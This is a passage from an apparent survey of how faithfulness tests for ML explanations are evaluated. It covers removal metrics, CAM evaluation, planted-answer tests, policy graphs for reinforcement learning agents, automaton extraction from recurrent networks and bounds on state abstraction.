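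Shanklin and colleagues use the example of the notice that US lenders must send when they turn down an application, stating the "principal reasons". Researchers at the bank Wells Fargo proposed choosing these reasons with Shapley values. The procedure groups related variables into factors, compares the applicant with an approved reference profile, and names the factors with the largest contributions. Shanklin and colleagues show that this amounts to choosing the notice that does best on one faithfulness test. The test replaces different sets of factors with their reference values and correlates the fall in the score with the share of the notice's factors that were replaced. They then ask whether the lending setting justifies that test.

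There is a fairly clear case for using a reference profile close to the approval line. A notice explains why the bank refused an applicant instead of approving them, and applicants need to learn where they fell short. One of the methods in the official guidance compares the applicant with people at or slightly above the passing score. The bank's procedure allows a profile close to the line, but its illustration uses one at the favourable 75th percentile of each predictor.

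Interactions between factors are harder to handle. Suppose that a short credit history and heavy use of available credit raise the log-odds of default by 4, but only when they occur together. Late payments add 3 and recent credit inquiries add 2.5, each independently. Each interacting factor gets a Shapley value of 2, so a notice with two reasons lists late payments and inquiries. Yet correcting either interacting factor alone would lower the log-odds by 4, more than correcting either listed factor. If the credit-use figure were an error in the applicant's file, nothing in the notice would prompt the applicant to check it.

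Ranking factors by the effect of removing each one alone would solve this problem but create another. When either of two adverse factors is enough to trigger a penalty, as with the two inputs at (1, 1), removing one changes nothing, so neither would appear on the notice. Shanklin and colleagues offer no rule to settle this, but their advice does let an auditor reject a test that measures the wrong thing. If a notice is meant to help people find the one correction that matters, a high score for dividing up joint effects fairly is not good evidence that it does so.

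### Why removal misleads

Even with the right criterion, a removal test can be unreliable. Like SHAP, it requires a replacement for the missing feature, and the result can depend on the replacement. In the example network, replacing the inputs with 0 gives the explanation {x1, x2} a comprehensiveness of 1. Replacing them with 0.5, their average value if they are spread evenly between 0 and 1, gives the same explanation a comprehensiveness of 0, because the output at (0.5, 0.5) is still 1.

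The altered input may also be unlike anything in the training data. If hundreds of grey pixels are scattered over a photograph, a classifier's confidence may fall because the image is strange rather than because of what the original pixels showed. Tomsett and colleagues note that some replacements should cause less of this problem than others, but nobody can tell in advance which ones. ROAR avoids the problem by retraining on the altered images, but it then tests the retrained network instead of the original.

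A test can also favour a method because the two compute similar things. Shanklin and colleagues show that when infidelity removes one feature at a time, the scores with the lowest infidelity are the drops in output from those removals. Occlusion, a popular attribution method, computes exactly these drops, so it gets the best result on any network, provided that it uses the same replacement value. Different removals can favour different scores. With KernelSHAP's weights, the scores must add up to the drop in output when all features are removed, and among scores that meet this condition in the example network, (0.5, 0.5) has the lowest infidelity. Sarpong and Commey describe an even more circular practice, grading attributions by how closely they add up to the change in output. Methods designed to satisfy completeness, such as integrated gradients, pass automatically.

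Poppi, Cornia and colleagues (2021), in *Revisiting The Evaluation of Class Activation Mapping for Explainability*, showed how badly a popular test can fail by building an explanation that explains nothing. They were studying class activation maps, or CAMs, which are heat maps made from a weighted sum of the activations in a late layer of an image classifier. A common test, average drop, multiplies the image by its heat map and measures the percentage of confidence lost:

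average drop = max(0, y − o)/y × 100

y is the confidence on the full image and o is the confidence on the masked image. This is a form of sufficiency, and it doesn't limit the size of the rationale. "Fake-CAM" gives a weight of 1 to every pixel except the top-left one, which gets 0, so the masked image is almost identical to the original.

On the 50,000 validation images of ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photographs, Fake-CAM had an average drop of 0.15% with the network VGG-16, compared with 26.13% for the best genuine method, Score-CAM, and 66.42% for the widely used Grad-CAM. Fake-CAM had the lowest average drop on all six networks tested. It also came first on four of the six in average increase, which measures how often the network is more confident on the masked image than on the original. Deletion curves correctly ranked Fake-CAM last on all six networks. On VGG-16, its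 deletion area was 32.87, against 8.82 to 11.59 for the genuine methods. Insertion was less reliable, since Fake-CAM beat three of the five genuine methods on VGG-16.

Poppi and colleagues proposed a combined score, ADCC, which also penalises maps that highlight too much and maps that change when the method runs again on the masked image. Fake-CAM scores 0.01 out of 100 on it. However, *How to Evaluate and Refine your CAM* (2026) reports another manipulation that earns a trivial map a high ADCC score, and proposes a new combined measure.

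Tomsett and colleagues checked whether ordinary removal tests agree with one another. They trained one network on CIFAR-10, a set of small images in ten classes, and produced heat maps with four attribution methods. They added a fifth map from an edge detector, which uses only the image and not the network. They graded the maps with AOPC twice, first removing the most relevant pixels first and then the least relevant first. In the second version, a slow decline is good. Their third measure was the correlation between each pixel's score and the effect of removing that pixel alone.

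The first two tests gave opposite rankings. When the least relevant pixels were removed first, the edge detector and a method called deep Taylor decomposition did best, and the gradient multiplied by the input did worst. When the most relevant pixels were removed first and replaced with the average colour, the gradient multiplied by the input did best. This is partly because painting every pixel along an edge in the average colour leaves the edge visible and only alters its contrast, so maps that highlight edges score worse when those pixels are removed early. Random colours destroy the edges more thoroughly, and using them also changed which method did best.

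The rankings also varied from image to image. Tomsett and colleagues measured this with Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 when every image yields the same ranking of methods and 0 when the rankings agree no more than by chance. Researchers often treat values below 0.65 as unreliable. The highest value for any test was 0.48, and without the edge detector, which stood out consistently, it was 0.37. So knowing which method ranks best on average doesn't help much in deciding which map to trust for a new image.

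Agreement between different tests was weak too. For heat maps made with SHAP, the correlation between the single-pixel measure and AOPC with the most relevant pixels first was 0.00, and the highest value for any method was 0.34. The two AOPC tests correlated positively, up to 0.77 for SHAP, which means they tended to disagree, because a high value is good on one and bad on the other. Probably the network loses confidence quickly on some images whichever pixels are removed. Tomsett and colleagues used a single network and dataset, and they present their results as an illustration that such tests can be unreliable, not as proof that they always are. A follow-up, *Enhancing Post-Hoc Explanation Benchmark Reliability for Image Classification* (2023), uses the same agreement statistic and proposes changes to how the networks are trained to make the rankings steadier.

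### Tests with a planted answer

Another approach is to arrange the network or its data so that at least part of the correct explanation is known. The sanity checks that Adebayo and colleagues published in 2018 are an early, modest version of this. One check replaces a network's trained weights with random numbers and recomputes the heat map. If the map hardly changes, it cannot be showing what the network learned. Passing is weak evidence that the map is correct, since a map can depend on the weights and still be wrong. The check also drew attention to how closely some heat maps resemble the output of an edge detector.

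In *Towards Better Understanding Attribution Methods*, Rao, Böhle and Schiele arranged four photographs in a two-by-two grid and gave each its own classifier output, with no connection to the other three photographs. Any credit that a method assigns to another photograph must therefore be an error. They put the same class in the top-left and bottom-right corners to catch methods that highlight everything resembling the class, whether or not the classifier used it. They tested each method on 2,000 such cases and scored it by the share of positive credit that landed in the right photograph.

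Gradient-based methods, including integrated gradients, were nearly perfect, but this is expected because the slope with respect to a disconnected photograph is always 0. The test therefore checks the dummy property, which integrated gradients provably satisfies. The failures are more informative. Grad-CAM highlighted both photographs of the repeated class because it averages gradients over the whole grid before weighting the activations. RISE, which scores pixels by covering the image with random masks, gave noisy results for about half the grids because it spreads credit across pixels that share a mask.

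The disconnected grid cannot show whether credit is placed correctly within the target photograph. Rao and colleagues also tested ordinary grids, where the network sees all four photographs at once. When applied to the pixels, gradient-based methods placed nearly as much positive credit outside the target photograph as inside it. Some of the credit outside it may be accurate, because the network may use features from the other photographs. They also found that integrated gradients did about as well as Grad-CAM when both explained only the last layers, so much of Grad-CAM's apparent advantage came from explaining a smaller part of the network.

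Tests with watermarks are closer to practical use. In a well-known 2019 case, a network was sorting pictures into horses and cars, and a heat map highlighted a photographer's watermark that was more common in one class than the other. Many people took this as proof that heat maps can reveal when a network has learned a shortcut. In *Feature salience*, Clark, Oliveira and colleagues (2026) tested this claim with 4,800 photographs each of cats and dogs. For one set of networks, they stamped a watermark on 80% of the dog photographs and 20% of the cat photographs, which made it a useful clue. For a second set, they stamped half of each class, so the watermark was useless as a clue. They trained a third set on photographs without watermarks.

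The first set of networks did learn the shortcut. Their accuracy fell from 0.92 to 0.79 on test images whose watermarks carried no information. Clark and colleagues measured accuracy as the probability that a network ranks a random picture of one class above a random picture of the other. In the heat maps from all five attribution methods, the watermarked area received about twice the average importance per pixel whenever a watermark was present, however the network had been trained. Across the three kinds of training, the presence of a watermark explained between 45% and 67% of the variation in that area's importance, while whether the watermark had been a useful clue explained only 2% to 3%.

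Clark and colleagues conclude that visual prominence drives the scores, mostly independently of the network. To support this, they reversed the colour encoding so that large numbers stood for dark pixels. The pictures stayed the same and the networks performed equally well, but for three of the five methods the watermark's importance mostly fell instead of rising. The baseline might partly explain this. Integrated gradients multiplies each slope by the pixel's distance from its baseline value, and a baseline of 0 means black under one encoding and white under the other.

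Their results don't quite show that the heat maps were unfaithful. A network trained with useless watermarks may need to detect the watermark to subtract it from the picture beneath. Networks trained without watermarks also reacted to them, since their accuracy fell from 0.90 to 0.85 when the watermarks were mostly on dogs. A heat map that highlights the watermark in these networks could therefore be an accurate account of what affected the output. But someone looking for shortcuts would still have trouble using the map, because it looks much the same whether or not the network relies on the watermark.

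With artificial grammars, researchers know more fully which features a network must use. Jumelet and Zuidema (2023), in *Feature Interactions Reveal Linguistic Structure in Language Models*, trained small networks to tell valid strings of symbols from slightly corrupted ones, until the networks made no mistakes on the training or test strings. In the simplest language, a string is valid if its first two symbols are identical. A network that makes no mistakes must be comparing those two symbols, so a method that scores pairs of features should rank that pair first. The method gets a score of 1 if it always does so, while random rankings get about 0.5.

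Scores depended more on what replaced the removed symbols than on the choice of method. The simplest method, group ablation, removes both symbols of a pair and records the change in output. It scored 0.49 when zeros replaced the symbols, 1.00 when the replacements came from valid strings, and 0.53 when they came from corrupted strings. Another method, Archipelago, scored higher with replacements from corrupted strings (1.00) than with those from valid strings (0.24).

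In a second language, made of nested round and square brackets, group ablation scored 0.68 when it replaced brackets with zeros and 1.00 when it replaced each bracket with the other type. Swapping types preserves the structure of the string, but it is possible only because the language has two types of bracket. Jumelet and Zuidema also tested RoBERTa, a language model trained to judge whether English sentences are acceptable, and compared the pair scores with the grammatical links between words. Zeros gave some of the best results, between 0.70 and 0.75 for three of the methods. These results are weaker evidence than those for the artificial languages, because the links are only a guess at what the model uses. Even so, a setting that works on a toy language evidently needs to be checked before it is used on a real one. Jumelet and Zuidema regard this as a key open problem for all explanation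 methods.

### Editing a model to plant its reasons

Language models can also explain their answers in words, and tests of these explanations give conflicting results too. *When Do Explanations Help In-Context Learning?* (2026) applied two faithfulness tests to explanations for a set of question-answering problems. Across four models, the tests gave opposite results in an average of 48% of cases.

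Zaman and Srivastava (2025), in *A Causal Lens for Evaluating Faithfulness Metrics*, devised a way to measure how reliable faithfulness tests are. They edit a model's knowledge in two ways that lead to the same answer. For example, one version treats Rihanna as a researcher and the other treats her as a lawyer. Both should answer no when asked whether Rihanna is a singer, but for different reasons. The explanation "Rihanna is a researcher" is faithful to the first version and unfaithful to the second. A test's causal diagnosticity is the share of such pairs in which it gives the faithful explanation the higher score, so random guessing would score 0.5.

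One study assessed seven tests on four tasks with two models, Qwen2.5-7B and Gemma-2-9B. Several of the tests are removal tests applied to written reasoning. "Early answering" cuts the reasoning short, and "filler tokens" replaces it with dots. If the model was using the reasoning, its answer should change. No test scored significantly above chance (0.5) on every task with both models. The filler test scored 0.82 on fact-checking questions with Qwen and 0.28 on the same questions with Gemma. The most dependable test rewords the reasoning, which should leave the answer unchanged if the explanation is faithful. It scored above 0.5 in all eight comparisons, but significantly so in only five. On questions that need several steps of reasoning, no test did significantly better than chance.

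Two of the tests scored close to 0, probably because of ties rather than because they are far worse than guessing. In their standard form, these tests give coarse results, so they often assign the same score to both explanations, and the diagnosticity formula counts a tie as a failure. Zaman and Srivastava compared yes-or-no and graded versions of four other tests on Qwen, and the graded versions did much better in every comparison. On fact-checking, the filler test rose from 0.01 to 0.82.

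The planted answer is also correct only if the edit works. Zaman and Srivastava made most of their edits by stating the new facts in the prompt, and a model may not reason from them. To check, they measured how often the edited model assigned the higher probability to the supposedly faithful explanation. It nearly always did for fact-checking, but it did so in fewer than half of the cases for analogies such as "Athens is to Greece as Paris is to France", where some edits moved a famous capital to another city. A low diagnosticity score on the analogy task may therefore mean that the edit failed and the planted answer was wrong.

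## Summarising a policy as a graph of abstract states

The methods covered so far explain one output at a time. An agent makes a long series of decisions, each of which changes the situation in which it makes the next. A supervisor can't tell from a list of the features behind the agent's latest move what it will do five moves later. Topin and Veloso (2019) proposed summarising the agent's whole behaviour as a small graph in *Generation of Policy-Level Explanations for Reinforcement Learning*. Each node is an abstract state, a group of situations that the agent treats alike, and each arrow is labelled with the probability of moving from one group to another.

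### States, policies and values

Researchers usually model the agent's surroundings as a Markov decision process, which has five parts:

- States: the situations the agent can be in, each described here by the values of its features.
- Actions: what the agent can do.
- Transition probabilities: how likely each next state is, given the current state and the action.
- Rewards: a number the agent receives after each step.
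- A discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, which can make later rewards count for less.

"Markov" means that the next state depends only on the current state and action, and not on how the agent got there.

A policy π is the rule by which the agent picks an action in each state. In deep reinforcement learning, a neural network computes the policy, and training adjusts the network by trial and error so that the agent collects more reward. A deterministic policy always picks the same action in a given state, while a stochastic one draws the action at random from a set of probabilities. The value of a state is the total discounted reward the agent can expect if it starts there and follows π:

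Vπ(s₀) = E[Σ γᵗ R(sₜ, π(sₜ), sₜ₊₁)], for t = 0, 1, 2, …

Many training methods learn an estimate of this function along with the policy, so a trained agent usually comes with one.

For example, an agent is walking down a corridor towards an exit, with a reward of −1 per step and γ = 1. There are four states, given by whether a light is on and whether a radio is on, and neither changes during the walk. The policy is to walk forward in all four states, and the radio makes no difference. With the light on, a step always reaches the exit, so the value is −1. In the dark, a step reaches the exit half the time and otherwise leaves the agent where it was, so the agent needs two steps on average and the value is −2.

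### Building the graph

Topin and Veloso's method needs the policy, its value function and a sample of transitions, each of which records a state, the action taken and the next state. Transitions left over from training will do, once the user has discarded those in which the agent took an action that the final policy would not take. The method then works as follows:

1. Group the transitions by action.
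2. Within each group, give every feature an importance score.
3. Find the highest score in any group and split that group in two, according to whether the feature is 0 or 1.
4. Recompute the scores for the two new groups, and keep splitting until every score is below a threshold ε.
5. For each pair of groups, take the share of transitions from one that lead to the other as the probability on the arrow.

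The score of a binary feature f is

I = (q₀ − q₁) × √(p₀ p₁)

where q₀ and q₁ are the average values of the group's states with f = 0 and with f = 1, and p₀ and p₁ are the shares of the group with each. The method uses the size of the score and ignores its sign.

In the corridor, the agent always walks, so all the transitions start in one group. Suppose the sample contains equal numbers of transitions from each of the four states. The average value is −2 with the light off and −1 with it on, so the light's score is (−2 + 1) × √(0.5 × 0.5) = −0.5. The average is −1.5 whether the radio is on or off, so the radio scores 0. With a threshold of 0.1, the method splits the group by the light. Within each half, the light no longer varies and the radio still scores 0, so the splitting stops. The finished graph has two nodes besides the exit. From "light on", walking leads to the exit with probability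 1. From "light off", it leads to the exit with probability 0.5 and back to "light off" with probability 0.5. This summary is accurate and correctly leaves out the radio.

Topin and Veloso would ideally group states from which the agent would take the same actions, now and at every later step. Checking this directly often takes too much computation, so they use value as a proxy, arguing that states with similar values probably lead to similar futures. However, states with equal values can lead to different actions. For example, an agent might set off in the same direction from two states, then climb the stairs from one and take an equally slow lift from the other. The two states have equal values, so the method has no basis for separating them.

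Topin and Veloso set the threshold ε to the smallest gap in expected reward between the best action and the second best. They take a score below ε to mean that switching the feature should not change the value by more than ε. The formula doesn't quite support this, because √(p₀ p₁) is never more than 0.5, so two averages can differ by 2ε without causing a split, and by much more if the feature is rare. For example, if a feature is present in 1% of the group and changes the average value by 10, its score is just under 1, the threshold they used in their experiments.

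### Tests on a manufacturing task

Topin and Veloso tested the method on PrereqWorld, an artificial task they designed. The agent has to make a particular item, but making an item may require certain other items and usually uses them up. One binary feature per item records whether the agent has it, so a version with 15 items has 2¹⁵ = 32,768 states. Every step except the last has a reward of −1. In the stochastic versions, each prerequisite has some chance of not being used up.

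The first experiment tested whether the graph identifies the features that matter in a given state. Topin and Veloso built graphs for versions with 15 items from some of the non-terminal states, used them to label each feature important or unimportant, and compared the labels with correct answers computed for each version. Over 93% of the labels were right with graphs built from 10% of the states, and 98.7% with graphs built from 80%. They suspect that the remaining errors come from the order of the splits, since the method always chooses the split with the highest score and never revises earlier ones. These percentages are hard to judge without knowing how many features matter in a typical state. If only 2 of the 15 did, labelling every feature unimportant would be right 87% of the time.

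They also used the graph to predict the agent's actions several steps ahead. The predictions were consistently correct in deterministic versions of the task. In two stochastic versions, accuracy declined gradually as they predicted further ahead.

The graphs stayed small across tasks with between 32 and about a billion states. Each added item doubled the number of states, but the number of nodes grew more slowly than the number of items. Topin and Veloso infer that a graph's size depends more on how many steps the agent needs to finish than on how many states exist.

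The policies in these tests came from value iteration, which repeatedly updates the value of every state until the values stop changing, and not from a neural network. The method therefore had exact values and an optimal policy to work with, whereas a network's value estimates contain errors and can be inconsistent with its policy. An optimal policy also follows the structure of the task closely, so a good description of PrereqWorld would have explained the agent well. The results are good evidence that the method can recover the structure of a well-understood task, but much weaker evidence that it would be faithful to a trained network with quirks in its behaviour.

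### A light with two switches

Topin and Veloso reason that if a group mixes states that the agent treats differently, at least one feature should have a high score. But a feature may matter only in combination with another. Suppose the description of the corridor gives the positions of two switches instead of mentioning the light or the radio, and the switches are wired like those on a staircase, so that the light is on when they differ. Logicians call this relationship "exclusive or" (XOR).

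| Switch A | Switch B | Light | Value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Down | Down | Off | −2 |
| Down | Up | On | −1 |
| Up | Down | On | −1 |
| Up | Up | Off | −2 |

The average value is −1.5 whether switch A is down or up, so switch A's score is 0. Switch B's score is also 0. The method therefore never splits the group, however low the threshold, and returns a single node from which walking leads to the exit with probability 0.75 and back to the same node with probability 0.25. Anyone reading the graph would conclude that the switches are irrelevant, although together they determine how long the walk takes.

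The scores are exactly 0 only because the four combinations are equally common in the sample. In an uneven sample, they would usually be slightly higher. If the method then split on one switch, the other would get a high score and the graph would be correct, but whether it split would depend on chance variation in the sample. Adding a feature for "the switches differ" would solve the problem, but someone would have to think of including it. Scoring features in pairs would also work here, though it would miss the same pattern with three switches.

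The single node gives wrong predictions as well. To look several steps ahead, the method assumes that the next abstract state depends only on the current one. The original corridor has this property, but the merged one doesn't. An agent that is still walking after one step must be in the dark, so its chance of leaving on the next step is 0.5, while the graph still puts it at 0.75. If the agent is equally likely to start in any of the four states, the error grows as follows:

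| Steps taken | Still walking, according to the graph | Still walking in fact |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 25% | 25% |
| 2 | 6.3% | 12.5% |
| 3 | 1.6% | 6.3% |
| 4 | 0.4% | 3.1% |

The graph's prediction is exact for one step but too low by a factor of eight after four steps. The same kind of error may explain some of the decline in accuracy on stochastic PrereqWorld, since Topin and Veloso also averaged the transition probabilities over each group. Mathematicians have proved limits on the size of such errors for some ways of merging states.

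### Fidelity as the rate of matching actions

McCalmone, Le and colleagues (2022), in *CAPS*, build a similar graph by clustering. From fewer than 500 steps of the agent's behaviour, they record each state with its value and the chosen action. They add artificial data points spread evenly over the same space and train a decision tree to tell the real points from the artificial ones. The regions where real points are concentrated become the abstract states. Cutting the tree at a lower or higher level gives a coarser or finer graph, and the method recommends the level that minimises

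value error + average entropy of the actions within a cluster + α × number of clusters

Entropy measures unpredictability, and it is 0 if the agent takes the same action throughout a cluster. The constant α sets the penalty for a large graph. The value error compares each cluster's average value with an estimate based on the clusters that follow it. As published, this estimate leaves out the reward for the step itself, so even the accurate two-node graph of the corridor would have an error of 1 at both nodes.

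To test the graphs, McCalmone and colleagues ran each neural network agent for about 2,000 steps and measured how often its action matched the one given by the graph. This rate, which they call fidelity, measures behavioural faithfulness. They averaged it over ten graphs for each method in each of five small environments, including blackjack and a task in which a car has to rock back and forth to get out of a valley. CAPS matched or beat two earlier kinds of policy graph, including Topin and Veloso's, in four of the five environments. The results appear only as bar charts, without exact figures.

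The exception is a small grid beside a cliff, where Topin and Veloso's method does better. Liu, McCalmon and colleagues (2023) explain in *A novel policy-graph approach with natural language and counterfactual abstractions* that the method can memorise the action for each state there. A table listing every state with its action would have perfect fidelity for any deterministic policy, but it would not summarise the policy. Fidelity therefore means little unless the size of the graph is also reported.

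High fidelity can be uninformative in other ways too. If an agent moves right 90% of the time, the explanation "It moves right" has a fidelity of 90% but omits every interesting decision. Fidelity can also understate how well an explanation describes a stochastic policy. If the agent chooses between two actions with equal probability, a graph that names a single action can't be right more than half the time, however well it describes the agent. Fidelity also covers only the actions, so it doesn't test the graph's arrows. The single-node graph of the corridor has a fidelity of 100% because the agent always walks, but it gives the wrong probability that the agent is still in the corridor after two steps.

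*Fidelity-Induced Interpretable Policy Extraction for Reinforcement Learning* (2023) criticises earlier methods that train a simple policy to stand in for a network, because they try to increase the stand-in's reward and ignore its fidelity, or how closely it acts like the original. A stand-in may earn as much reward as the network by using a different strategy. The paper proposes adding a measure of fidelity to the training feedback. In the strategy game StarCraft II, this improved both consistency and performance over the methods it was compared with.

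*ATA* (2025), short for Abstract-Train-Abstract, goes further and changes the network itself. It trains the agent on abstract states from the start, then forms clusters in which all states share an action. Training this way makes the clusters larger. The paper reports up to 26.63% higher fidelity than the best previous method, with competitive rewards. However, the method produces a new agent that is easier to summarise, so it does not help explain an agent already in use.

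A person can also choose the groups. *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes a method that groups states that satisfy the same predicates, statements such as "the light is on". An SMT solver, a program that decides whether a set of logical conditions can all be true at once, then works out the transitions. A well-chosen predicate would handle the two switches easily. But the groups depend on which predicates the person wrote, and the agent may act differently in two states that those predicates can't distinguish.

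### Searching for the states where an action stays the same

*STACHE* (Elashkin and Grumberg, 2025) gives up summarising the whole policy in order to explain one action exactly. It describes each state by a few factors, such as position and destination, and counts two states as neighbours if they differ by one unit in a numerical factor or in the value of one categorical factor. The search starts from the state in question and checks which action the policy takes in each neighbouring state. States with the same action join the "robustness region", and the search continues to their neighbours. The search also records states where the action differs, but does not continue beyond them. It returns the full robustness region, which is the connected set of states around the starting point in which the agent takes the same action, and the smallest changes that would make the agent act differently.

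The method queries the policy for every state in the region, so it involves no approximation. It doesn't need access to the network's weights, but it requires a deterministic policy and discrete states.

One test environment is a 500-state game in which a taxi collects a passenger on a five-by-five grid. In a state where a trained network picks up the passenger, the region contains 3 states, which differ only in the passenger's destination. Moving the taxi or the passenger changes the action, as it should. In another state, the network drives south to fetch the passenger, and the region contains 125 states, a quarter of the total. Halfway through training, the network mistakenly went north from that state, and the region contained only that state.

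The size of a region therefore has to be judged against the task, since the region should be small for picking up a passenger and large for driving across the grid. In a second game, where the agent walks to a goal, Elashkin and Grumberg found a region of 16 states around one forward step and only 2 around another. They consider the second decision brittle and say it shows a lack of confidence. It may, but a small region only shows that the starting state is close to a point where the action changes, and a good policy has such points too.

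The regions also depend on which factors the user chooses to describe the states. Suppose the agent in the corridor waits when it is dark and walks when it is light. If the light is one of the factors, the region around a dark state contains every dark state. If the factors are the two switches, the region around "both down" contains only that state. The agent also waits when both are up, but that state is excluded because changing one switch at a time passes through a state where the agent walks. Both regions are exact, and the second correctly shows that flipping either switch would change the action, which Topin and Veloso's averages would not show.

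An exact search has to visit the whole region, so it is slow when regions are large. Elashkin and Grumberg offer a shorter version that stops once it has found all the smallest changes. Neither version predicts what the agent will do next, and both examine some states that could never occur in play.

### Extracting an automaton from a recurrent network

The graphs above group the states of the environment. A recurrent neural network also has its own state, a vector of numbers that it updates after reading each symbol in a sequence. *Extracting Automata from Recurrent Neural Networks Using Queries and Counterexamples* (Weiss, Goldberg and Yahav, 2017) summarises networks that accept or reject strings of symbols. The summary is a deterministic finite automaton, a graph in which each symbol leads from the current node to exactly one next node and some nodes are marked "accept".

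They use L*, an algorithm that Dana Angluin published in 1987. It learns an automaton by asking a teacher whether particular strings are accepted and whether a proposed automaton is correct. If the automaton is wrong, the teacher gives a string that it misclassifies. L* puts two strings in the same node only if they have led to the same verdict under every continuation tried so far. Suppose a network accepts strings with an odd number of 1s. It rejects the empty string and accepts "1", so they need separate nodes. It rejects "11" but accepts it once another 1 is added, just as with the empty string, so those two strings share a node. Two nodes are enough. This is the two-switch problem again, with each 1 flipping a switch, and L* solves it because it compares verdicts after further input instead of averaging over one feature at a time.

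Running the network answers the first kind of question. The second is harder because there are infinitely many strings to check. Weiss and colleagues approximate the answer by building a second automaton directly from the network. They divide the network's state vectors into regions and treat each region as a node, starting with a single region that contains every vector. They then explore this automaton in parallel with the one L* proposed. When the two classify a string differently, the method runs the network on that string to check which is right. L* receives the string as a counterexample if its automaton was wrong, and the method splits a region if the regions were too coarse. The process ends when the two automata agree or time runs out.

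Every counterexample is a real string on which the proposed automaton and the network disagree, so the automaton is never more complicated than the network's behaviour requires. But agreement between the two automata doesn't prove that either matches the network, since both can be wrong in the same way. In one experiment, the process stopped early with a two-node automaton that matched the network poorly.

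The method worked well on networks trained on simple languages. For each of seven standard test languages, it recovered the right automaton in under two seconds. In 36 of 54 further experiments with randomly generated languages, it recovered exactly the language the network had been trained on. An older method, which divides the range of each number in the state vector into equal intervals, often produced automata with more than 60,000 nodes for networks that Weiss and colleagues summarised with about ten.

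Weiss and colleagues' most interesting results concern networks that had learned something slightly different from the intended rule. They trained two networks to recognise strings with balanced brackets. No finite automaton can do this for every depth of nesting. Each automaton that L* produced was correct down to some depth, and a counterexample then led to one that was correct one level deeper. The final automata agreed with the networks on 99.98% of the training strings. When the researchers looked for counterexamples by random sampling instead, agreement was only 87% for one network and 94% for the other. Near the end of one extraction, the method found an unbalanced string that the network accepted, although the network had made no mistakes on more than 44,000 training strings. It would therefore have been plausible but false to explain that network as checking that the brackets balance.

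The extraction fails on more complicated behaviour but can still be informative. Weiss and colleagues trained a network to recognise simple email addresses, and it made no errors on 40,000 training strings or 2,000 test strings. Within seconds, the method found that the network also accepted "25.net". It later produced an automaton with 134 nodes, which did little better than chance on the training strings, and then ran out of time. Random sampling found no counterexamples in the same period.

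Even a successful extraction is evidence only of behavioural faithfulness. L* learns only from which strings are accepted or rejected, and the regions of state vectors serve only to find counterexamples. In *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning*, Milani, Topin and colleagues (2022) make the same point about agents whose recurrent networks have been converted into small state machines. Such an agent acts as if it were following the machine, but it doesn't work that way internally. Milani and colleagues add that minimising a machine can merge states that mean different things, which makes the machine harder to understand even when its outputs are still correct.

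## What can be proved about state abstraction

The experiments in the previous section show how well policy graphs and automata did on particular tasks. Some ways of merging states also have proven guarantees that hold for every task of a given kind. A state abstraction is a map φ that merges states by sending each detailed state s to an abstract state φ(s). An agent that uses the map treats all states with the same φ(s) alike. The theorems limit how much reward the agent can lose by doing this, or how far a smaller model's predictions can differ from the original's. They guarantee much less about whether the abstraction predicts what a particular network will do.

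### Merging states at no cost

Planning or predicting with an abstraction requires a smaller Markov decision process whose states are the groups. *Near Optimal Behavior via Approximate State Abstraction* (Abel, Hershkowitz and Littman, 2016) builds one by averaging. It gives each original state a weight, with the weights in each group adding up to 1. The reward for an action in a group is the weighted average of its members' rewards for that action, and the probability of moving to another group is averaged the same way. The 0.75 chance of reaching the exit in the single-node graph of the corridor is such an average.

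Li, Walsh and Littman (2006), in *Towards a Unified Theory of State Abstraction for MDPs*, organised earlier definitions of abstraction into five types, each of which merges states only if some quantity is exactly equal in them. One type, closely related to bisimulation, requires equal rewards and equal probabilities of moving into each group of merged states. Another requires equal optimal action values Q*(s, a), the total discounted reward for taking action a in state s and acting as well as possible afterwards. For both types, the best policy for the merged model is also optimal in the original.

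Abel and colleagues illustrate this with a grid 10 rows high and 4 columns wide. The agent can move left, right or up, and it gets a reward only at the top. Moving sideways never brings it closer, so all the states in a row have the same action values, and the explanation "only the height matters" is exactly right for this task. Merging each row reduces the 40 states to 10, and a grid with a million columns would also shrink to 10.

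States with equal action values can lead to different events. Suppose the discount factor γ is 0.9, and an agent gets a reward of 0.9 immediately in one state and a reward of 1 a step later in another. Both states are worth 0.9, so an abstraction based on action values can merge them. Merging them does not make the agent's decisions worse, but the merged model is wrong about when the reward will arrive. Bisimulation would keep the two states separate.

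### The cost of merging similar states

Exact equality is rare. When Abel and colleagues generated a random decision process with 100 states, no two states had identical action values, so an exact abstraction could not merge any of them. They therefore allow a tolerance ε and merge two states only if

|Q*(s₁, a) − Q*(s₂, a)| ≤ ε for every action a

This must hold for every pair of states in a group. If each state only had to resemble its nearest neighbour, a long chain of small differences could put states with very different values in the same group.

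The main theorem concerns an agent that looks up the group of its current state and takes the best action for that group in the small model. Starting from any state, this agent's expected reward falls short of the optimum by at most

2ε/(1 − γ)²

The proof has three steps. The figures below are for ε = 0.01 and γ = 0.9.

1. The small model's action values are close to the true ones. Averaging over a group changes an action's value by at most ε. The same thing happens at each later step, where discounting makes it count for less. The total error is at most ε + γε + γ²ε + …, which equals ε/(1 − γ), or 0.1.
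2. The action that looks best in the small model is nearly the best. The model might overrate it by 0.1 and underrate the truly best action by 0.1. Taking it once and acting optimally afterwards therefore costs at most 2ε/(1 − γ), or 0.2.
3. The agent may make such a mistake at every step. Adding up the discounted losses multiplies the limit by another 1/(1 − γ), which gives 2.

Abel and colleagues scale rewards to lie between 0 and 1, so no policy can earn more than 1/(1 − γ). At γ = 0.9 this maximum is 10, so a limit of 2 on the loss is useful. At γ = 0.99 the maximum is 100 and the limit on the loss is 200, so the theorem guarantees nothing. The limit reaches the maximum when ε is (1 − γ)/2, which is 0.05 at γ = 0.9 but only 0.005 at γ = 0.99.

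Actual losses can be much smaller than the theorem's limit. Abel and colleagues tested the method on five small tasks with γ = 0.95, where the limit reaches the maximum possible loss of 20 at ε = 0.025. In a taxi game, tolerances between 0.02 and 0.025 shrank the model without any loss of value, although the theorem allows a loss of 16 to 20. Larger tolerances reduced value steeply. Abel and colleagues explain that once the abstraction hides something the agent needs to finish the trip, the agent gets no reward. In the random process, which has many near-optimal policies, value declined gradually. The limit depends only on ε and γ, so it doesn't reflect this difference between the tasks.

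These experiments also required solving each task first, because the merging rule uses optimal action values. A second rule avoids this by comparing rewards and transition probabilities directly, with a tolerance of ε for each. However, its guarantee is far weaker:

2ε × (1 + γ(|S| − 1))/(1 − γ)³

Here |S| is the number of original states. The limit grows with |S| because small errors in transition probabilities can add up over many destination states. For 100 states and γ = 0.95, the limit is uninformative unless ε is below about 0.000013.

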